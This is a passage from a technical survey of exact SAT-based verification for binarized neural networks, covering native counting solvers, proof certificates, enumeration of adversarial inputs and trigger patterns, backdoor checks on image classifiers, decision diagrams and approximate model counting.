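On the full domain, the forbidden output alone forces none of the input bits, so the solver has to branch. If it tries x1 = 0, it reaches the same conflict and learns the single-variable clause (x1), which excludes eight of the 16 inputs. It then jumps back to the start, where the clause forces x1 = 1. If it next tries x3 = 0, h1 forces x2 = 1, and h2 is already true. Only x4 is left, and either value works. Choosing 1 gives the harmful input 1101.

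### Early searches with ordinary clauses

The first exact searches of BNNs wrote the whole problem as clauses and passed it to an off-the-shelf solver. Narodytska and colleagues took 200 correctly classified images from each of three sets of digits. For each image, the solver had five minutes to find a small change that altered the network's label or prove that none existed. On plain MNIST digits, with changes of up to one brightness level per pixel, it settled 180 of the 200 cases in an average of 77 seconds.

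On digits with a photographic background, the solver settled 191 cases when pixels could change by one level, but only 104 when they could change by five. A larger domain has more harmful inputs but is harder to search completely. The number of images the solver proved safe fell from 138 to 3. It found harmful inputs for some of the others and ran out of time on the rest.

Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the network after its first block of layers. The solver finds a permitted image and the bits that the first block produces from it, then checks whether the remaining layers can turn those bits into a wrong label. If they cannot, it finds a subset of the bits that is enough to rule out a wrong label, and excludes every image that produces those same bit values. This works like clause learning applied to a whole block. Splitting settled more background cases for the largest changes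 (116 instead of 104), but fewer plain-digit cases for the smallest (171 instead of 180).

### Propagating by counting

Much of the solver's work in these searches was propagating values through the counting circuits one clause at a time. Jia and Rinard avoided this with MiniSatCS, an extension of the solver MiniSat. It stores each neuron as a single cardinality constraint and updates counters as the neuron's inputs get values.

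CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a later solver by Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), described in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, works in a similar way. Say that an input matches if it equals its weight. Let k be the number of matches the neuron needs, T the number of inputs that already match, and U the number that have no value yet. The final count must lie between T and T + U, which gives these rules:

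| Neuron's output | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| not set | T ≥ k | output is 1 |
| not set | T + U < k | output is 0 |
| 1 | T + U = k | all U remaining inputs must match |
| 0 | T = k - 1 | none of the U remaining inputs may match |
| 1 | T + U < k | conflict |
| 0 | T ≥ k | conflict |

In the four-bit example with x1 = 0, neuron h1 has k = 2, T = 0 and U = 2, so x2 and x3 must both be 1. Neuron h2 also has T + U = 2, so x3 must be 0. Applying the same rule twice replaces the five rows of the earlier table.

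To learn from a conflict, the solver also needs a clause that gives the reason for each deduction. Take a neuron with 100 inputs that outputs 1 if at least 60 match. Once 41 inputs fail to match, the output must be 0. The reason is a clause stating that the output is 0 or at least one of those 41 inputs matches. The neuron implies one such clause for every set of 41 inputs, far too many to write out in advance. A solver with native counting can use any of these clauses, but it writes one down only when analysing a conflict requires it.

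CryptoMiniSat-BNN also keeps these reasons as short as possible. If the output is 0 and 53 inputs match where 50 would be enough to cause a conflict, MiniSatCS puts all 53 into the conflict clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts in only 50, because a shorter clause excludes more assignments.

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with three other solvers on several networks, using 40 test images for each. The widest gaps were on networks that were hard but still solvable. On one MNIST network with four convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, the mean times per image were:

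| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSatCS | one cardinality constraint | 0.66 s |
| RoundingSat | two inequalities with whole-number weights | 33.9 s |
| Z3 | inequalities, converted to sorting circuits when needed | 146.6 s |
| MiniSat | clauses from a sequential counter | 225.9 s |

MiniSatCS was the fastest solver in every setting tested, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100. It is built on MiniSat, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that native counting causes the speedup. Replacing the sequential counter with a cardinality network did not consistently make MiniSat faster, probably because the thresholds in the neural networks were small.

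Yang and colleagues later ran both native solvers on 960 robustness queries from the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues. Each query asked whether flipping up to a certain number of input bits could change a BNN's output. Both solvers answered every query. CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds per query, and MiniSatCS took at most 309. A harmful input existed for 835 queries, and the other 125 were UNSAT. The networks are small by current standards. The benchmark comes from earlier work on Boolean methods, and Yang and colleagues call the BNNs those methods could handle "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons in a few layers.

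### Training networks that are easier to search

Jia and Rinard also changed the networks. Setting many weights to zero helps a solver because each neuron then depends on fewer inputs. The usual method, ternary quantization, sets a weight to zero if its trained value is close to zero. In convolutional networks, this puts most of the zeros in the large final layers and leaves the early layers dense. Dense early layers are hard for a solver because the network reuses their weights at many positions in the image.

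Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that only decides whether the weight is zero. Training can therefore remove a weight without first shrinking its value. On a small MNIST network, the two methods produced similar totals but very different distributions of zeros:

| | Ternary quantization | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights in total | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights in each of the four layers | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
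| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |

This speedup came with almost no loss of accuracy. But BinMask alone did not help on a larger MNIST network, where about 70% of the queries reached the one-hour limit with either method. Jia and Rinard attribute this to high thresholds, which averaged more than 115 in both versions.

A neuron whose threshold is half its number of inputs is the hardest to predict. If its inputs are random, it is equally likely to output 0 or 1, and the solver usually has to set many inputs before the output follows. If the threshold is 3, three matching inputs are enough to settle the output. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty to the training objective for each neuron with a threshold b above 5:

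penalty = η · max(b - 5, 0)

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. The tests used larger networks trained to resist changes in pixel brightness of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| η | MNIST: mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
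| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.37% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty cut the mean time per query from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The true speedup is larger, because 65% of the queries on the network without a penalty had not finished by the one-hour limit.

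The CIFAR-10 result is less favourable. Accuracy fell by almost 19 points, although the weakest penalty gave nearly all of the speedup and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Most of these queries were also fast without the penalty, with a median time of 0.05 seconds. The mean was high because 5% of the queries (two images) timed out.

However, the networks should be compared on robustness as well as accuracy on unchanged images. The CIFAR-10 network without a penalty was provably robust on none of the 40 test images, so most of the solver's fast answers for it were harmful inputs. The network with the strongest penalty was provably robust on about 20% of the full test set. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty favours robustness over ordinary accuracy by limiting what the network can represent.

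Solving times are also short because of how these networks round their inputs. Jia and Rinard made the rounding step slightly larger than twice the largest change they planned to test. On MNIST, the step was 0.61, so each pixel has only three levels. A change of up to 0.3 in either direction covers a range of 0.6, which is less than one step, so the rounded pixel can take at most two values and the solver has at most one free bit per pixel. This is legitimate because the rounding is part of the network, but a network that uses all 256 brightness levels would give the solver a much larger set of inputs to search.

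The size of the domain and the network's training both affected solving time. For the larger MNIST network trained to resist changes of 0.1, the mean solving time rose from 0.0025 seconds for changes of 0.1 to 0.127 seconds for changes of 0.3. Training the same design to resist changes of 0.3 reduced the mean time for changes of 0.3 to 0.004 seconds. This may be because a robust network's output depends less on small details of the input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses.

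Jia and Rinard also searched a pair of networks that rejects an image unless both give it the same label, so an attack has to make both give the same wrong label. With changes of up to 0.3, the solver found such an attack for 17.2% of MNIST images, compared with 33.6% and 22.4% for the two networks alone. The queries took 0.003 seconds on average. Requiring the two labels to match takes only a few extra Boolean constraints, but Jia and Rinard consider this requirement hard to state as a continuous optimization problem that a solver can handle efficiently.

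### Speed and robustness compared with ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture. Checking a BNN was 338 to 2,441 times faster, including the time to write the formula. For the larger CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 2/255, checking took 0.18 seconds per image for the BNN and 366 seconds for the ordinary network. The times come from different machines, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

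Ordinary networks have improved a great deal since then. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with newer methods and checked with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ordinary networks. The "proved robust" column gives verified accuracy, the measure used earlier for the truth-table network TTnet.

| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
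| BNN of Jia and Rinard | 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary network, as Jia and Rinard report it | 2/255 | 61.4% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network in Ladner and colleagues | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| BNN of Jia and Rinard | 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary network, as Jia and Rinard report it | 8/255 | 42.8% | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary network in Ladner and colleagues | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

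The time limit was 120 seconds per image for the older networks and 1,000 seconds for the newer ones. TTnet is close to the BNN here, with 32.3% and 21.1%. For someone who only wants a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the newer ordinary networks are clearly the better choice. But every query on the Boolean networks finishes, usually in a fraction of a second, and gives an exact answer. Jia and Rinard had earlier used rounding errors to fool ordinary networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

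### Certificates

A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the input that the solver returns. The check is harder for networks with floating-point numbers, so the 2026 rules of the neural network verification competition have a separate category for inputs that violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

An UNSAT answer comes with no input to test, so a user has to trust the solver or ask for a certificate. The certificate lists the clauses that the solver derived, ending with the empty clause, which has no parts and can never be true. To check a derived clause, a separate program assumes that every part of the clause is false and propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones. The checker doesn't search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

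Standard certificates allow only reasoning with clauses, which is why MiniSatCS cannot produce them. Yang and colleagues added a step that derives a clause directly from a neuron. They illustrate it with a small formula, given here with simpler variable names:

- (a OR NOT b) and (NOT a OR c) are clauses.
- An odd number of a, b and c must be true, which is an XOR condition.
- The neuron's output y is 1 if at least two of a, NOT b and c are true.
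- y is 0.

The solver tries c = 1. Since y is 0, at most one of the neuron's three inputs may match, so a must be false and b true. This violates the first clause, and the solver learns (NOT c). With c false, the second clause makes a false and the first then makes b false. Now none of the three variables is true, which violates the XOR condition. The certificate records this reasoning in seven steps:

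| Derived clause | Follows from |
|---|---|
| (NOT a OR NOT c) | the neuron, with y = 0 |
| (b OR NOT c) | the neuron, with y = 0 |
| (NOT c) | the two clauses above and (a OR NOT b) |
| (NOT a) | (NOT c) and (NOT a OR c) |
| (NOT b) | (NOT a) and (a OR NOT b) |
| (a OR b OR c) | the XOR condition |
| empty clause | the last four clauses |

The solver supports XOR conditions because approximate model counting depends on them. During a long search, it records a neuron's clause in the certificate only if it uses that clause to analyse a conflict, which keeps the certificate short. An intermediate program then adds hints about which earlier clauses each step needs. Nobody has to trust this program, because the final checker verifies every step. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

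The test of the whole process covered the 125 UNSAT cases in the benchmark, with a limit of 500 seconds. One rival toolchain used ordinary clauses, and the other used inequalities with whole-number weights.

| Solver and checker | Solved | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN with cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr (clauses) | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat with VeriPB (inequalities) | 123 | 67 |

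RoundingSat solved almost every case, but VeriPB could not check many of its certificates in time, so those results were left unverified. Counting both solving and checking, the new toolchain was nine times faster than the one with clauses and 18 times faster than the one with inequalities, on the cases that both toolchains in each comparison certified.

The certificates exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN itself. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites "fewer than k inputs match" as "at least a certain number do not match", which reverses the role of every input. The program made this change in the constraint but not in the lists that record which counter to update when an input gets a value, so it miscounted and drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues write that this error would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. They noticed it when they ran the benchmark through the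 certificate checker, and then fixed it.

Without certificates, such errors can go unnoticed. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results or reported harmful inputs without supplying them. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, two others 94 and 58 times, and α,β-CROWN, the winner, once. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation if the tool making it supplies a valid harmful input. A false proof can therefore escape detection if no other tool finds a harmful input. The organisers also include 100 artificial problems with known answers, built by turning random Boolean formulas into ordinary networks. They eventually want to require certificates for UNSAT answers.

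A certificate does not cover the translation from the network to the formula. If the translation program reads a weight with the wrong sign, the checker will correctly confirm a proof about the wrong network. Native constraints make the translation easier to inspect, since each neuron takes one line instead of thousands of clauses, and that line lists its inputs, threshold and output.

### Larger binarized networks in the verification competition

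Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed a BNN benchmark in 2023 for the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which still used it in 2026. The benchmark's three networks recognize 43 kinds of German traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. For comparison, a fully connected MNIST network on which Jia and Rinard tested their solver had about 18,000 non-zero parameters.

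The two more accurate networks classify 96.5% and 95.3% of the German test images correctly, but contain some real numbers from batch normalization. The third has only binary parameters and reaches 81.5%. For each of the benchmark's 45 queries, a tool has eight minutes to determine whether changing each pixel by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels can alter the predicted sign.

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that four of the seven tools in the 2023 competition each handled between 6 and 36 of these queries. The paper attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters, inputs and classes, and to the networks not being sparse. The best total is impressive for networks of this size, but it counts harmful inputs found together with proofs that none exist, and proofs are usually harder.

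The strongest tools across the whole 2026 competition use bound propagation. They compute a range of possible values for each neuron over a set of inputs, and split the set when the ranges are too wide to settle the query. The counting rules of the native SAT solvers apply a similar idea to bits, since T and T + U are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's count. But bound-propagation tools work on many parts of the problem in parallel on graphics processors, and they also handle ordinary networks.

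Neither MiniSatCS nor CryptoMiniSat-BNN was among the 13 tools in 2026, so the competition provides no direct comparison on these networks. The traffic-sign queries would be a much harder test for them than the ones they have solved quickly. Jia and Rinard encode a pixel that can take m different values with m - 1 bits. A change of up to 15 levels in either direction allows 31 values, so each of the 12,288 colour values in the largest images needs 30 bits. This gives about 370,000 free bits, compared with at most 784 in their MNIST queries.

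## Listing every harmful input and every trigger pattern

When the solver returns SAT, it gives one harmful input. To find the others, one can add a clause that excludes that input and rerun the solver, repeating until it returns UNSAT. Practical methods shorten the list by finding patterns that each cover many harmful inputs.

### Blocking clauses

Suppose the solver returns 1101 in the four-bit example. The clause (NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3 OR NOT x4) is false on 1101 and true on every other input, so adding this "blocking clause" removes only that input. A blocking clause needs only the input bits, because they determine all the other variables. In the first four rounds, the solver returns 1100, 1101, 1011 and 1111. In the fifth, it returns UNSAT, which proves that the list is complete.

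Listing each harmful input requires one solver call and one blocking clause to exclude it from later searches. *Disjoint Partial Enumeration without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2023) explains that these clauses fill the memory and slow down unit propagation. One family of test formulas in the paper groups the variables into pairs and requires at least one variable in each pair to be true. Each pair allows three combinations, so a formula with 50 variables has 3^25 solutions, or about 850 billion.

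### Shrinking each solution

Some bits of a harmful input may not affect whether it is harmful. The input 1101 stays harmful if x4 changes to 0, so the solver can drop x4 and record the partial assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0. The blocking clause has three parts instead of four and excludes both 1100 and 1101. If the solver next returns 1111, it can drop x2, which also covers 1011. The third call returns UNSAT. A partial assignment that sets m of n bits covers 2^(n-m) inputs.

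The solver of Spallitta and colleagues, TabularAllSAT, shrinks solutions but needs no blocking clauses. After each solution, it flips the most recent choice that the solution still needs and continues from there, so it never returns to a part of the search that it has finished. For (x1 OR x2 OR x3), which has seven solutions, it lists three partial assignments:

| Partial assignment | Solutions covered |
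|---|---|
| x3 = 1 | 4 |
| x3 = 0, x2 = 1 | 2 |
| x3 = 0, x2 = 0, x1 = 1 | 1 |

These partial assignments do not overlap, so the numbers of full assignments they cover add up to the total count. The drawback is that the solver can drop only its latest choices, even if dropping an earlier one would give a shorter partial assignment. *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (2024) gives an example in which a solver without this restriction cycles between the same two partial assignments forever.

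TabularAllSAT listed every solution to 1,939 of 1,960 test formulas within 20 minutes each. A solver with blocking clauses finished 1,440, and 1,217 when it also shortened its solutions. None of the formulas came from neural networks, and Spallitta and colleagues chose formulas with many solutions that can be shortened.

BNNs may need longer lists. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs match their weights. Fixing any 50 inputs to match forces this output, and fixing fewer does not, so there are about 10^29 shortest partial assignments that force it. With a threshold of 3, there are only 161,700, each fixing three bits. The low thresholds that Jia and Rinard used to speed up single queries should therefore also shorten these lists.

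### Minimal trigger patterns

A trigger pattern is a partial assignment that forces the forbidden behaviour, whatever the other bits are. It is minimal if dropping any one of its bits would allow a harmless input.

One can derive the minimal trigger patterns of the four-bit example by hand. Every harmful input has x1 = 1. Given that, h1 outputs 1 if x2 or x3 is 1, and h2 outputs 1 if x3 is 0 or x4 is 1. An input is therefore harmful exactly when

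x1 AND (x2 OR x3) AND (NOT x3 OR x4)

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives four combinations. One of them, x3 AND NOT x3, is impossible, and the other three are the patterns:

| Minimal trigger pattern | Free bit | Harmful inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | x4 | 1100, 1101 |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | x2 | 1011, 1111 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 | x3 | 1101, 1111 |

No pattern with two bits exists. Such a pattern would cover four inputs, so it would have to cover all the harmful inputs, but they agree only on x1.

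The patterns with x3 = 0 and x3 = 1 cover all four harmful inputs, so a solver that blocks each pattern it finds may stop before it finds the pattern x1 = x2 = x4 = 1. It would then have covered every harmful input but missed the only pattern that an attacker who cannot control x3 can use. Someone who wants to know which bits are dangerous to expose therefore needs all the minimal patterns, which can be a much longer list.

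### Shrinking with a second solver

Shrinking works poorly on the clauses of a translated circuit, because Tseitin's method gives every gate a variable, and the clauses for a gate are satisfied only if that variable has a value. Fried, Nadel and Shalmon (2023), in *AllSAT for Combinational Circuits*, found that tools designed for circuits scale substantially better than general enumeration tools run on the circuit's clauses. One of their methods marks an input bit as unknown and passes this value through the gates. If the output is still 1, the method can drop that bit.

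This test misses some trigger patterns. In the circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), setting a = 1 forces the output to be 1. But if b is unknown, the test treats both AND gates as unknown, so the output is unknown too. *Entailing Generalization Boosts Enumeration* (Fried, Nadel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second SAT solver, given the same circuit but with the output required to be 0. This formula is UNSAT when the input bits are set to a known solution. The solver can report which of those bits it needed for the contradiction, and these form a trigger pattern. The method then tries to remove each remaining bit in turn.

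With both kinds of shrinking, the tool completed the list for 94 of 97 circuits within an hour, compared with 85 for the best earlier method. Its lists were also much shorter on average. The test circuits came mostly from chip design, so we don't yet know how well the method works on BNNs or logic gate networks.

### Triggers restricted to certain bits

Let s be the bits that a trigger pattern sets and r the bits it leaves free. On the full domain, the question is:

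does an s exist such that, for all r, the input (s, r) is harmful?

A SAT query has only the "exists" part. If s may be any set of bits, the extra "for all" adds little difficulty, because any harmful input is a trigger pattern with no free bits, and a solver can shrink it to a minimal one with at most one further query per bit. The problem becomes harder when the pattern may use only certain bits, such as the pixels in one corner of a picture, or only a limited number of them. Running the network once is enough to check whether an input is harmful, but checking a proposed trigger pattern takes a SAT query to show that no completion is harmless. Computer scientists generally believe that exists-forall problems are harder than SAT.

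A common method for such problems alternates between a proposer and a counterexample finder, which are both SAT solvers:

1. The proposer looks for a setting of the permitted bits that is harmful with every completion collected so far. At the start there are none, so any setting will do.
2. The counterexample finder fixes this setting and looks for a completion that makes the input harmless. If none exists, the setting is a trigger pattern.
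3. Otherwise, the proposer's formula gains a copy of the network with the free bits set to that completion, and the process repeats. If the proposer returns UNSAT, the permitted bits allow no trigger pattern.

Suppose an attacker in the four-bit example controls x1, x2 and x4:

| Round | Proposed x1, x2, x4 | Harmless completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | x3 = 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | x3 = 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | none |

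If the attacker controls only x1 and x2, the proposer might start with x1 = 1, x2 = 1. The counterexample is x3 = 1, x4 = 0. No setting of x1 and x2 is harmful with those values of x3 and x4, so the proposer returns UNSAT without trying the other three settings.

Each counterexample rules out at least the current proposal, so the process always ends. But it may take many rounds, and each round adds another copy of the network to the formula.

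### Triggers that work on a sample of inputs

Real backdoors rarely work on every input. An attacker typically adds a small mark to some of the training pictures and labels those pictures with a target class. The trained network then assigns this class to most pictures that carry the mark. A proof that no trigger pattern works on every input would therefore not rule out a mark that works on 95% of pictures.

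In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) ask whether any mark of a given size, covering the same pixels in every picture, has a success rate of at least θ. Their method takes K random pictures and looks for one mark that sends all of them to the target class. Because the mark only has to work on these K pictures, the search can be written as an ordinary existence problem, using K copies of the network that share the mark's pixels. The proposer in the alternating method solves the same kind of problem. If no mark works on the sample, no mark of that size works on every picture, but a mark that works on the sample may still fail on other pictures.

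A statistical test extends the result beyond the sample. A sample of K random pictures is safe if no single mark works on all of them. A mark with success rate θ works on all K pictures with probability θ^K, so if such a mark exists, at most a fraction 1 - θ^K of samples are safe. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 41%. If clearly more than 41% of the tested samples are safe, the test rules out such a mark. With error rates of 1%, the test needed 95 to 188 samples for a small example network, depending on the target class.

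The choice of K is a compromise. With K = 1, the method will nearly always find a mark, since changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a network on one picture. With a large K, almost every sample is safe even if the network has a backdoor, so the test needs many samples to tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

Pham and Sun studied ordinary networks, so they used bound propagation instead of SAT. For each possible position of the mark, they computed linear bounds on the network's outputs for each picture and passed the combined constraints to a solver. Because the bounds are approximate, the solver may fail to exclude a mark that does not work. In that case, a separate optimization step tries to construct one that does.

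They tested marks of 3 × 3 pixels on 51 MNIST networks, most with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and a few with up to 1,024. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target class, they proved that no mark worked on all of the first 100 test pictures, excluding those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. The full statistical test was much slower, so they ran it on only six small networks. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it cleared three networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. Lowering θ to 0.8 caused more timeouts and also revealed marks for two target classes in a network that nobody had tampered with, so finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

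They also trained 45 networks on tampered data. The optimization step recovered the planted white square in 33 of them. In the other 12, the backdoor did not work well enough to test.

### Decision diagrams

Instead of listing patterns one at a time, one can convert the whole formula into a structure from which lists and counts are easy to read. This is called compilation. The best-known structure is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. In the ordered version used here, every path tests the bits in the same order. The four-bit example needs four nodes:

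| Node | Bit tested | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | harmless | go to B |
| B | x3 | go to C | go to D |
| C | x2 | harmless | harmful |
| D | x4 | harmless | harmful |

Two paths lead from A to "harmful". One sets x1 = 1, x3 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the other sets x1 = 1, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1. Together they list all the harmful inputs without overlap. Counting starts at the bottom, where half the inputs that reach C and half of those that reach D are harmful. The share at B is the average of the two, which is also one half. The share at A is the average of zero (for x1 = 0) and one half (for x1 = 1), so a quarter of all 16 inputs, or four, are harmful.

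This count takes time proportional to the number of nodes, but the diagram can be huge. Its size depends on the order of the bits. Testing x2 before x3 takes five nodes here, and for larger formulas a bad order can take exponentially more nodes than a good one. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

A single neuron is easy to compile because its diagram only has to track how many inputs have matched so far. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction with k(n - k + 1) nodes for "at least k of n bits are true". The neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 takes 2,550 nodes, although it has about 10^29 minimal patterns. Combining neurons is difficult because the diagram then has to track many counts at once.

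### Other tractable circuits

A more general structure is the deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). This is a circuit of AND and OR gates, with negation only at the inputs, that meets two conditions. The inputs of an AND gate must depend on different variables, and no two inputs of an OR gate may be true at once. One can then find the share of harmful inputs by multiplying at each AND gate and adding at each OR gate. For example, the four-bit query becomes

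x1 AND ((NOT x3 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4))

and the share is 1/2 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/4. Joining the three minimal trigger patterns with an OR gate would break the second condition. Adding their shares gives 3/8, which is too high because 1101 and 1111 each match two patterns.

*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) states that current compilers usually produce a restricted form in which each OR gate separates two cases by the value of one variable, such as x3 here.

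*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) used a related structure, the sentential decision diagram (SDD). SDDs include ordered BDDs as a special case but can be exponentially smaller. The networks had binary signals but real-valued weights, and they distinguished between two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. They were very small, with two layers of filters that reduced each image to a 3 × 3 grid, followed by a single output neuron.

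Shi and colleagues compiled a network that separated 0s from 1s with 98.7% accuracy into an SDD with 5,900 nodes, covering all 2^256 possible images. They used the SDD to find three white pixels in an image of a 0 that were enough to make the network classify it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. When they kept these three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0. The three pixels are therefore a trigger pattern, even though nobody had attacked the network.

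The same kind of analysis showed a large difference between two networks that separated 1s from 2s with 98.2% and 96.9% accuracy. Across all possible images, altering the first network's answer took an average of 11.8 pixel changes, and altering the second's took 3.6. Most possible images look like noise, however, and on the test images the averages were closer, at 4.5 and 2.6.

### How large a network can be compiled

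Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on BNNs for all ten MNIST digits, with images reduced to black and white and in most cases shrunk. For five small networks, they tried to compile the full input domain within eight hours:

| Input bits | Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Time | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.1% | 28 s | 17,636 |
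| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 3.0 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | timeout | not completed |

These results are not impressive, because a program could try every input one by one. With 16 input bits, there are only 65,536 inputs. The 36-bit network has 69 billion, but trying them all at about 6 million per second, a plausible speed for a network with 25 hidden neurons, would take no longer than compiling the network did.

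Compilation is much more useful when the domain is small compared with the full input space. Zhang and colleagues also compiled networks with up to 784 input bits and 200 hidden neurons, but only for images that differ from a given one in a few pixels. The tool succeeded in all 80 cases for changes of up to four pixels, and in 48 for changes of up to six. One network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons took an average of four minutes for changes of up to six pixels. This domain contains about 300 trillion images, far too many to test one by one in that time. The number of neurons per layer affected the difficulty of compilation more than the number of layers. For two networks with 100 inputs and layers of 100 neurons, the tool ran out of memory in every six-pixel case.

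On such a domain, the diagrams also give trigger patterns, though with a narrower guarantee. Zhang and colleagues took one image of a 1 and let only the top row of 28 pixels vary. They found settings of some of these pixels that made the network classify the image as a 2 or a 5, whatever the values of the other pixels in the row. The guarantee holds only if the other 27 rows are unchanged.

A later version of the tool is faster for large networks and domains because it runs parts of the compilation in parallel. But the largest networks in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had only 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. Networks whose numbers have several bits are even harder to analyze, and *QVIP* (2022) concludes that methods based on decision diagrams can hardly be extended to them.

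## Counting harmful inputs and estimating how often they occur

A full list of harmful inputs or a decision diagram is too large for most networks, but one can estimate the number of harmful inputs without either. The most successful method adds random constraints to the formula until few solutions are left, counts those, and scales up the count. This estimates how many bit patterns in the domain are harmful, but does not measure how often they occur in use, because some inputs are far more common than others.

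### Halving the solutions at random

To make a random XOR constraint, the counter includes each input bit with probability one half. It then requires the XOR of the included bits to equal 0 or 1, chosen at random. On average, half of the harmful inputs satisfy such a constraint. With m constraints, about one in 2^m harmful inputs is left, so if the solver finds n inputs that satisfy all m, the estimated total is n · 2^m.

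In the four-bit example, the harmful inputs are 1100, 1101, 1011 and 1111. The constraint x2 XOR x4 = 1 leaves 1100 and 1011, which gives the estimate 2 · 2 = 4, the true count. Other constraints do worse. For example, x1 XOR x2 = 1 leaves only 1011 and gives the estimate 2. There are 32 possible constraints, one for each set of bits and each required value:

| Harmful inputs left | Estimate | Number of constraints |
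|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |

The average estimate is exactly 4, but any single estimate may be far off. Leaving more solutions makes each estimate more precise, because the standard deviation of the number left is at most the square root of its average. If 50 solutions are left on average, the standard deviation is at most about 7, or 14% of the average. In the example, 2 solutions are left on average and the standard deviation is 1, or 50%.

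Repeating the process with new constraints and taking the median also makes the estimate more reliable. In the example, the probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count is 62.5% for a single estimate and 88.5% for the median of nine.

ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, combines both ideas. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) describes a similar procedure for formulas that may also contain real numbers. In outline, the counter works as follows:

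1. Calculate a threshold and a number of repetitions from the accuracy the user wants.
2. Look for solutions without any XOR constraints. If they run out before the threshold, report the exact count and stop.
3. Otherwise, find a number of constraints m that brings the solutions below the threshold, and count the n solutions left.
4. Record n · 2^m and repeat step 3 with new random constraints.
5. Report the median of the recorded estimates.

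Because of step 2, a count of zero is an ordinary UNSAT answer rather than an estimate. If a domain has 2^60 harmful inputs, about 54 constraints leave around 64 of them, so each repetition has to find only a few dozen inputs instead of a billion billion. The counter can find the number of constraints, m, by binary search.

A random XOR constraint over 100 input bits includes about 50 of them, and a constraint that long is hard to express as clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses the solver CryptoMiniSat, which handles XOR constraints together by Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations.

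### The guarantee

Write N for the true count and c for the estimate. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and the counter guarantees that

Pr[N/(1+ε) ≤ c ≤ (1+ε)N] ≥ 1 - δ

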